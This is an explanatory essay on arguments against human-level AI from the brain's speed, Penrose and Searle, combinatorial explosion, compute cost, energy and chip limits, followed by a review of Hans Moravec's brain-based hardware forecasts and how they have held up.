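Feldman and Ballard also gave the argument from the brain's slowness its standard form. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, and recognising a picture or a word takes a few hundred. That leaves time for between 30 steps in a row (if each takes 10 milliseconds and the whole act takes 300) and 100 (if each takes 5 and the whole act takes 500). Computer programs of the day needed thousands or millions of instructions for such tasks, if they could do them at all.

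The brain must therefore do a lot of work at each step, and it has enough synapses to do so. If each of its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses can act once per step, a hundred steps allow 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ synaptic operations.

Parallel methods have limits too, because they can require more neurons than the brain has. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* gives the example of detecting lines. More than a million cells carry signals from each retina. A separate unit for every line joining two points would require about 500 billion units, several times the number of neurons in the brain. The brain's method must therefore limit both the number of steps and the number of neurons.

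The time limit is even tighter in fast vision. People can classify a simple picture in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for perhaps ten neural stages. This seemed too short for neurons to send feedback to one another, so signals would have to travel straight through the visual system. But Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a memory network of interconnected neurons that responded continuously, and their results suggested that feedback could act quickly enough. So even for brains, the time limit doesn't determine the exact wiring, and counting steps as if all neurons updated on a common clock gives only a rough limit.

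It also doesn't limit what a serial computer can do, because the number of steps available depends on how long each one takes. A processor that completes a step every nanosecond can perform 500 million steps in half a second, and it can use them to do in sequence what the brain does in parallel.

### The cost of running a parallel network in sequence

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and at each step each unit copies the other's previous value. If A is 1 and B is 0, then after one step A should be 0 and B should be 1. If a serial processor updates A first and then copies A's new value into B, both units end up as 0. It can reproduce the parallel network's result exactly if it saves the old values until it has calculated all the new ones, which requires the extra memory that von Neumann mentioned.

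The remaining problem is time. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, and each unit receives signals from all 1,000 units in the layer before. Neurons working in parallel, at 5 milliseconds a layer, would finish in 50 milliseconds. A serial processor has to work through ten million connections (1,000 × 1,000 × 10) one at a time, multiplying each signal by its weight and adding the result to a running total.

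The table compares this with a hundred steps of a network with as many connections as the brain has synapses. The VAX, a common research computer of the 1980s, executed about a million instructions a second. The comparison assumes it needed only one instruction per connection, which is generous to the VAX.

| Machine | Ten-layer network | Brain-sized network, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in parallel, 5 milliseconds a step | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
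| VAX, a million connections a second | 10 seconds | 300 to 3,000 years |
| Serial processor, a billion connections a second | 0.01 seconds | 4 months to 3 years |

The faster serial processor beats the neurons on the small network but is far too slow on the large one. An H100, which is also digital but highly parallel, could run the large network in between ten seconds and a few minutes at its peak rate. However, it could not hold the weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s.

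The same equivalence between machines can also mislead in the other direction. In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, the engineer Robert J. Marks responds to the idea that massive parallelism gives the brain its advantage. He points out that Alan Turing's theoretical machine of the 1930s could in principle do anything a fast modern computer does, and infers that bigger computers won't start creating new ideas. But the equivalence shows only that extra speed doesn't enlarge the set of things a computer could calculate with unlimited time and memory, not that producing new ideas lies outside that set. Speed also matters in practice, because a machine that takes 300 years to recognise a face is useless even if its answer is correct.

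### Connectionists and their critics

Connectionists explain thinking through networks of simple units rather than through rules and symbols. They took the hundred-step constraint as evidence for their approach, which David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues set out in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, Thomas and McClelland (2022) recall that the approach was inspired by the observation that large, densely connected networks can solve some complex tasks fairly easily in a modest number of sequential steps.

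This argument was mainly a claim about how minds work, and connectionists tested their models by simulating them on ordinary computers. Some also wanted different machines. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Scott Fahlman and Geoffrey Hinton for the view that serial computers were too weak and that radically new parallel ones must replace them.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland brought the argument to a wider audience in *Could a Machine Think?* (*Scientific American*, January 1990). They accepted that, given enough time and memory, a conventional computer could calculate anything a parallel one could, but thought the brain's architecture had decisive practical advantages. The brain works quickly with slow parts, keeps functioning when some of them fail, and can reach a huge store of information within milliseconds. They expected symbolic programs to fall short, but saw a real prospect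 of AI in massively parallel machines that weren't biological.

In a 1988 paper, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already rejected the idea that the structure of the mind can be inferred from the brain's speed. They defended what they called classical architecture, in which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They distinguished cognitive architecture, the basic operations a mind performs on its representations, from implementation, the physical machinery that performs them. They thought the hundred-step constraint rules out only the absurd idea that brains implement thinking the way electronic computers do. A program's absolute speed depends on its hardware, and classical symbol processing can also run in parallel. They noted that even a VAX has electrical activity throughout almost the whole device at once, although most of its programs are serial.

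They went too far in saying that the constraint "excludes nothing". Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, gave a counterexample. One way to add two numbers is to take 1 from the second and add it to the first, repeating until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, yet most people can do the sum in under a second. They can't be using that method, even if the brain has time for 10,000 steps rather than 100. Speed is therefore evidence about how people think, although speed alone can't show whether they use symbols or networks.

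For AI, though, the important distinction is between method and machinery, because engineers can run a brain-like method on hardware that is nothing like a brain. Modern language models do this. Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed the five-minute Turing test, has 405 billion weights in only 126 layers. Each layer involves several operations in sequence, so a pass through the network takes a few hundred steps rather than a hundred, but that is still small compared with the number of weights. The model makes one pass for each token of its answer, so it works in parallel within a pass and serially from one token to the next.

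Connectionists were right about the importance of large networks of simple units. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people now use connectionist techniques very widely, though few still call themselves connectionists. Those who wanted parallel hardware were also right in practice. At a billion connections a second, a serial processor would take nearly seven minutes to produce one token with Llama's weights, and training the model would have taken it about 600 million years. But the parallel machines that solved this problem are digital, and their processors still fetch numbers from memory, so practical AI did not require a non-digital computer.

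Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection to connectionism was about structured symbols, not hardware. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and they argued that networks without structured symbols gave no reason to expect this, since a network might learn one sentence and not the other. Current language models handle both sentences easily, but related gaps occur. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent, but could name the celebrity from the parent much less often. Such gaps are a weakness in how the network learns, and replacing its digital chips with analogue ones would not by itself remove them.

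### Penrose and Searle

The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle both denied that running a program is enough for a mind, but only Penrose's argument implies that computers must perform worse than people. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose attributed to Searle the view that a computer could simulate a conscious brain's behaviour without being conscious. Penrose himself held that no computer could even simulate that behaviour properly.

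Roger Penrose started from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following those rules, or any others. He inferred that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably involving both quantum mechanics and gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that these processes occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons.

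Most critics reject the first step. A mathematician can see that the Gödel statement is true only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about all of their own reasoning. The physics is also in doubt. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would collapse in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too soon to affect a neuron. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time, though still under a thousandth of a second.

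Penrose's claim predicts a limit on computers' performance, but it is harder to test because he didn't name a piece of mathematics that people can do and no computer ever will. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This counts against any expectation that digital machines would be poor at mathematics. It doesn't directly refute Penrose, because Olympiad problems have ordinary proofs, which a computer could always have found in principle.

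Searle's argument is about understanding rather than performance. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. He argued that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, just as digestion requires the chemistry of a stomach rather than a simulation of it. He didn't say that such a machine had to be biological.

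John Searle applied his Chinese room argument to parallel machines in the 1990 issue of *Scientific American* that also carried Paul and Patricia Churchland's article. He replaced the room with a gymnasium full of people who each do the work of one unit in a network, and said that there was still no understanding of Chinese. He added that a serial computer can calculate whatever a parallel one can, so parallelism alone could not add understanding. The Churchlands answered that a gymnasium on the scale of a brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths, and that nobody's intuitions about such a system were reliable.

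Searle assumes that the man in the Chinese room answers perfectly, so how well language models perform is not evidence for or against his claim. The claim remains open, as Penrose's does, but for a different reason. Nobody has established which causal powers of the brain produce understanding, or whether a digital machine could have them.

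## Arguments from limits on computation, energy and chip progress

Some researchers accept that a digital computer could in principle be intelligent, but argue that nobody will be able to build, power or pay for one that is large enough. They have to show both that computing has a limit and that intelligence lies beyond it. Engineers can often measure the limit, but nobody knows the minimum computing that intelligence requires. The human brain uses about 20 watts, so no general law of physics can rule out human-level intelligence at low power. Arguments from limits therefore have to be about a particular technology or method.

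### The combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. He spent two months on the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also prints replies from other scientists. Lighthill found disappointment in every part of AI and identified one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine items grows far faster than the number of items.

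If a player in a game always has three possible moves, looking one move ahead means considering 3 positions, two moves ahead 9, and three moves ahead 27. Twenty moves ahead there are about 3.5 billion positions, and forty moves ahead about 12 billion billion. A computer a thousand times faster can search only about six moves further in the same time. With 35 possible moves a turn, roughly the average in chess, it can search less than two moves further. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, this explosion in the number of possibilities rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more computer power.

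Lighthill therefore thought machines could learn to recognise different speakers' words only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. The most impressive program of the time, by Terry Winograd, could hold a slow typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would develop a broad system that learned from a large body of knowledge.

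John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He said most of them used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He added that chess programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, so choosing which lines to examine mattered more than judging the final positions.

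A program can sometimes skip positions without risk of missing the best move. Suppose player A has three moves and player B has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Each has a score, which A wants to be high and B wants to be low. B's replies to A's first move lead to scores of 5, 6 and 7, so A can count on at least 5. B's first reply to A's second move leads to a 2. A can reject that move immediately, because B can hold A to 2 or less. If B's first reply to A's third move leads to a 4, A can reject that move too. The program has found the best move after examining five positions instead of nine. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, dates from the 1950s. If the program examines the moves in the best possible order, it needs to examine only about 118,000 of the 3.5 billion positions in a twenty-move search.

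Speech recognisers avoid the explosion in another way. If a recording has 100 short slices and each could be any of ten sounds, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. But the program only has to store the best sequence so far that ends in each sound. Extending ten sequences by ten possible sounds takes 100 comparisons per slice, or about 10,000 for the whole recording. In 1976 Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, kept only the most promising sequences at each step and recognised connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

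Training a neural network also avoids trying every possible setting of its weights. The program starts from a random setting and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. It may never find the best setting, but most tasks need only a good one.

Lighthill was right that exhaustive search would fail and that faster computers alone would not make it work. He also correctly predicted that the twentieth century would end without a general learning system of the kind he had in mind, and he declined to predict anything beyond that. But he wrongly treated the combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to learning in general. He had called the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s neural networks were reading the amounts on millions of bank cheques.

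In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues gave a modern version of the argument, offering a proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the computing required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could solve it. Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. A learner that had to cope with any pattern of behaviour would face an intractable problem, but human behaviour has structure, and a given learning method may suit that structure. The proof therefore does not establish that learning human-like behaviour is intractable. To repair it, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account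 of the patterns that real learning methods favour.

### The price of fewer errors

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made an argument based on cost. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had improved quickly, and they asked how much of the improvement had come from using more compute.

They expected that even in theory, training would need a lot of compute. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. If the network has to grow in step with the data, it also becomes four times as large. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much.

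The real figures were much worse. The team examined 1,058 papers on five tasks and had the most detail for ImageNet, a test in which programs name the main object in a photograph. On a plot of the logarithm of error rate against the logarithm of compute, the best-fitting straight line had a slope of −0.11. Compute therefore grew with about the ninth power of performance, and halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. The uncertainty ranged from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth, and compute explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance.

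Few papers on the other tasks gave such detailed information, so the team also estimated compute from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. On this measure, the compute needed for ImageNet rose with about the 14th power of the improvement in error. Cutting the error from 11.5 to 5 per cent is a 2.3-fold improvement, so it would take 2.3 to the 14th power, or roughly 100,000, times as much compute. An alternative curve, in which compute rises exponentially as errors fall, fitted the past about equally well but implied that far more compute would be needed.

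| Benchmark | Best error in 2020 | Target | Operations needed (power curve) | Cost (power curve) | Cost (exponential curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming objects) | 11.5% | 5% | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
| MS COCO (locating objects) | 46.7% | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions about a text) | 4.6% | 2% | 10²⁴ | $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in a text) | 6.5% | 2% | 10⁵² | $10³⁵ | $10⁷⁴ |
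| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |

The world economy produces roughly $10¹⁴ a year. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets if current trends continued, and that researchers would need much more efficient methods.

MS COCO gives the clearest test of the extrapolation. In 2023 a system called Co-DETR reduced the error to 34 per cent. The power curve implied that this would take about three million times the compute of the best system in 2020 and cost trillions of dollars. Co-DETR's main network had about 300 million weights, which is small by current standards. The curve was therefore badly wrong as a forecast, although the improvement came from the kind of efficiency gain that the paper had called for.

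The other targets turned out to be poor measures of progress. In 2022 Google's CoCa reduced the ImageNet error to 9 per cent, but Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated the year before that at least 6 per cent of the test set's labels were wrong. If so, a system could reach an error of 5 per cent only by matching some of the wrong labels. Susanna Rücker and Alan Akbik found a similar problem with CoNLL 2003 and corrected 7 per cent of its labels, and the best system's error on the corrected version was 2.9 per cent. Machines had overtaken the human score on SQuAD 1.1 before 2020, and researchers moved on to harder tests. The translation "error" is 100 minus a score for how closely the wording matches a reference translation, so an excellent translator who chooses different words still gets a high error.

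Thompson and colleagues were right that compute had driven progress and that simply buying more would become very expensive. But a curve fitted to existing systems cannot show how much compute the task itself requires, and their targets had little to do with whether machines could see or translate as well as people do.

### How long training runs could keep growing

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used for the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extended this trend and calculated what it would cost.

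They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. One petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on Google's chips at the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had taken about 3,600 to train. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would need a million, at a cost of $450 million. Sixteen more doublings would take four and a half years and multiply the cost by 65,000, so that by June 2026 training one model would cost more than the annual output of the United States. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

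The supply of chips would run out sooner. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Coordinating the chips was also becoming difficult. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and each copy of Megatron-Turing, a model with 530 billion weights, was spread across 280 chips. Chips that share a model have to keep exchanging results, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

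They predicted that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already broken, and they were right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations (5.8 million petaFLOPS-days) for Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about a thousandth of what the old trend implied for that date.

Growth in training compute slowed but remained very fast. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which means compute doubled every five or six months over those five years. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but developers relied on both. In 2022, developers found that, for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text did better, which made models easier to fit on the available chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about as much compute as Lohn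 and Musser had thought a model with 17.5 trillion weights would need, but it has only 405 billion. Meta trained it on about 16,000 chips at once, so congestion in the data passing between chips was manageable at that scale.

Later studies disagreed about how far growth would continue. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing because they were expensive to train and run. The think tank CNAS projected in 2024 that effective compute, which combines physical compute with the gains from better methods, could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4 without any fundamental breakthrough in chips.

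Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and signal delays between chips. Power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. Even so, Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level to reach that by the end of 2030.

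Some of the recent growth in training compute has come from training each model for longer, and that part cannot continue. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the length of the largest runs has grown by about 40 per cent a year and could reach a year around 2029. Epoch thinks runs longer than that are unlikely, because later runs with better chips and methods would overtake them. Developers would then have to add hardware faster to maintain the same growth in compute.

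Leading developers now seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders don't know the exact size of the biggest runs of 2026. Spending and power are easier to follow. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. That exceeds the $450 billion that Lohn and Musser gave as the modern equivalent of a year of the Apollo programme, though it pays for whole networks of data centres rather than one model. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI put the largest operating data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The build-out so far is consistent with Epoch's 2024 study, in which it forecast single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030.

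These studies concern the supply of compute, so they cannot show what a model trained with 2×10²⁹ operations could do. A limit on supply is an argument against human-level AI only if human-level AI needs more compute than that limit allows.

### Energy

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argued that a superintelligence running on existing types of computer would probably use orders of magnitude more energy than a highly industrialised country has available. They reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people would use far more energy than a brain, because its chips would be far less efficient. They then raised the estimate further, because human achievements come from whole societies and a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population rather than one person. They suggested that hardware modelled on biology might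 avoid this problem.

The calculation depends on how much power a machine needs to match one brain. *AHaH Computing* gave a figure of 7 gigawatts for a simulated human cortex. If each machine had to simulate a brain in detail at that power, a population of a million would need 7,000 terawatts, hundreds of times humanity's total rate of energy use.

Llama 3.1 can hold a conversation without simulating a brain, and needs 8×10¹² operations a second to do so. If an H100 serving many conversations at once achieves only 5 per cent of its peak speed, each conversation takes about a sixth of the chip and draws about 110 watts, as much as five or six brains. A million such conversations would draw about 110 megawatts before cooling, well within the capacity of Colossus 2. Llama is not a superintelligence, and a much more capable system might use far more energy for each answer. But machines already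 do some of what the brain does with tens of millions of times less power than the simulation would take.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least a minimum amount of heat, about 3×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7×10⁻¹³ joules for each low-precision operation, over 200 million times as much. The room for improvement is much smaller than that, because one operation erases many bits and reliable switches need a margin above the minimum. Landauer's limit is a sound result about the energy of computation, but it can't be used to work out how many operations intelligence takes.

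### One or two more years of scaling

Tim Dettmers has worked on making AI models run efficiently on limited hardware. He based his 2015 argument on a very high estimate of the brain's computing power, but *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the chips instead.

Dettmers first argues that moving data takes more time and energy than calculating with it. A processor keeps the data it needs soonest in small memories close to its calculating units and the rest in larger ones further away. The larger memories are slower, even when they use the same technology, because signals have further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily give a chip far more calculating units than its memory could supply with data. He also thinks that the transformer, the network design behind modern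 language models, is already close to the best physically possible way of combining nearby and distant information.

Next he argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each five-point gain on a test takes ten times as much compute as the last. Each gain costs the same if chips become ten times cheaper in between. If chips stop getting cheaper, successive gains cost $100 million, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and even the richest company soon has to stop.

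Dettmers believes that chips have stopped getting cheaper in this sense. He thinks the performance per cost of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. Once a chip uses 4 bits, the number of bits can be halved only twice more. He expects the gains from arranging chips better within racks and data centres to run out by 2026 or 2027, after which he expects costs to rise exponentially, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He thinks even a superintelligence would face the same limits when it tried to improve its own hardware.

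Dettmers thinks true AGI would have to do everything people do, including economically useful physical work. He expects robots to have limited effects, because data from the physical world is expensive to collect and many of the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth automating. A system that did all office work but no sewing would not contradict his claim, even though it would count as AGI under many other definitions. He does think AI is useful, and a month later he wrote that AI agents should write more than 90 per cent of code and text.

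The point about moving data is widely accepted. A commenter on the online essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* raised it as an objection, and the essay's author agreed about the important parts of hardware but doubted that the question was still very relevant to AGI.

The claim that chips peaked in 2018 is too strong. Lohn and Musser found some support for it in Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which offered only 5 per cent more standard 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. But AI developers mostly use lower precision. The V100 could perform about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 300 watts, and the H100 of 2022 about 990 trillion at 700 watts. That makes the H100 more than three times as efficient, even though the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, the special multiplying circuits and fast memory. The H100 also performs about eight times as many operations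 for roughly three times the price, or two to three times as many per dollar. That is slow progress for five years, and much slower than the growth in training compute, so Dettmers is right that most of that growth has had to come from larger budgets.

He had predicted an early end to progress before. A comment on the 2021 post *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* quotes him as saying that computing would reach its physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. He thought a further hundredfold gain in capability was realistic. This forecast failed, as models improved greatly over the next five years. His 2025 forecast gives different reasons, so the earlier failure doesn't refute it, but it is a reason for caution about a similar deadline.

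Dan Fu, who works on chip software at the cloud-computing company Together AI, published a reply within days. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' computing capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent, so better software could get much more out of existing chips. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had not yet released any trained on the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips. The two men debated their essays in January 2026 in The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

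Chips do have unused capacity, but part of it supports Dettmers's argument, because they often sit idle while waiting for data. That is the problem he described, and better software can remove only some of the waiting. Raising utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent would triple useful compute, but only once. If each further improvement takes ten times as much compute, tripling it provides about half of one improvement. Fu's point about the lag is a stronger answer to the two-year deadline, because it means that the models of late 2025 could not show what the latest hardware would achieve.

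Capability has not levelled off since Dettmers suggested that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024.

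This doesn't settle the dispute, because Dettmers expects steady gains at rapidly rising cost until the money or power runs out, and the largest technology companies increased their investment by more than three-quarters in 2026. The index also can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. Dettmers published his essay in December 2025, so the one or two years he allowed end between December 2026 and December 2027, and had not passed as of October 2026.

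## Forecasts that dated human-level AI from the brain's computing power

Dettmers used trends in chips to predict when progress would stop, but other researchers have used the same kind of trend to predict when machines will match people. They estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, then extrapolate the falling price of computing to find the year of hardware parity, when an affordable computer will match that estimate.

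Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a $1,000 computer performs 10¹², and computing per dollar doubles every 18 months. The computer is short by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, so a $1,000 computer will match the brain in 15 years. If the brain actually performs ten times as many operations, that happens only five years later, so even a large error about the brain changes the date fairly little. An error about the growth rate can change it more. If the doubling time is three years instead of 18 months, matching the brain takes 30 years.

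A forecaster who correctly predicts when hardware will match the brain's computing power still has to assume how long the software will take.

### Moravec's estimates

Hans Moravec revised his forecast several times between the 1970s and 2004. He began forecasting as a student at Stanford, while writing programs to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The programs took several minutes to process each image. Moravec blamed the computers, although his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing machines were fast enough for AI.

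In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second, each to an entire image of a million points. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure about tenfold because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. For the whole brain, he counted 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond, and found a gap of about a millionfold.

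At 1978 prices, he wrote, $1,000 would buy the parts for a computer somewhat slower than a PDP-10. He expected computing to become 1,000 times cheaper within ten years, so that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million such machines and put "human equivalence within reach". The forecast failed, by the figures in his own later work. A computer slightly faster than a PDP-10 still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion.

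Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood its function unusually well. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) notes that the optic nerve has a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about ten million detections a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

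Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had estimated 10¹³ operations a second, or 10 teraops. He later explained that he had scaled up by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 would put the brain at only 10¹² instructions a second. Nothing about the retina shows whether to scale by neuron count or by volume.

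Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second works out to only 1,000 per neuron. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but said he was estimating the computing power needed by efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time. As a check, he calculated that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the agreement is weak evidence for his estimate.

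Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his expectations had changed. The table combines his account with the dates in his earlier writings.

| Date of forecast | Estimate for the brain | Machine that would match it | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² operations a second | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | A million PDP-10s | A $1 million machine | About 1988 |
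| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | In the 2020s |

The dates moved later partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but mostly because by the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a special machine. His 1974 forecast had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, and his forecast from the end of the 1970s had assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories.

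### Whether Moravec dated the hardware or the intelligence

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses Moravec as its main example of how such forecasts go wrong. The essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec of 1988 announces that "strong AI" (later called AGI) will arrive around 2010.

Several readers objected that the real Moravec had made no such prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the date came from a sentence in *Mind Children* about when 10 teraops would become available if the trend continued. He thought Moravec expected large effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030. Another reader cited the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" as a prediction of human-level machines by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, then skimmed the book and concluded that the 40 years referred to the computing power of a personal computer. He also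 found a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

Moravec's other writings support the objectors. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he repeated the figure of ten trillion operations a second but allowed decades for the software. He expected simple household robots in 2000–2010, robots that learn in 2010–2020, robots that rehearse their actions in a simulated world in 2020–2030, and robots that reason like people in 2030–2040. His article *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities. In his 1998 paper, he thought machines would match the last human strengths within another half century. Yudkowsky's criticism fits the 1978 essay much better than the book, because in the essay Moravec did expect human equivalence roughly as soon as the hardware was affordable.

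Moravec's later hardware forecasts were good. In 2004, by his account, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, several years ahead of his 1988 forecast for supercomputers. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card released in 2025, performs about 56 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second. That is over five times his 1988 figure for the brain and a little more than half his 1998 figure, five years before his deadline. He was close, although the card is not a whole computer and its operations are not quite the instructions he was counting.

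He also thought a brain-like machine would need memory in proportion to its speed. He estimated 100 million megabytes, based on one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of that, so cheap hardware has nearly reached his estimate for speed but is still far below his estimate for memory.

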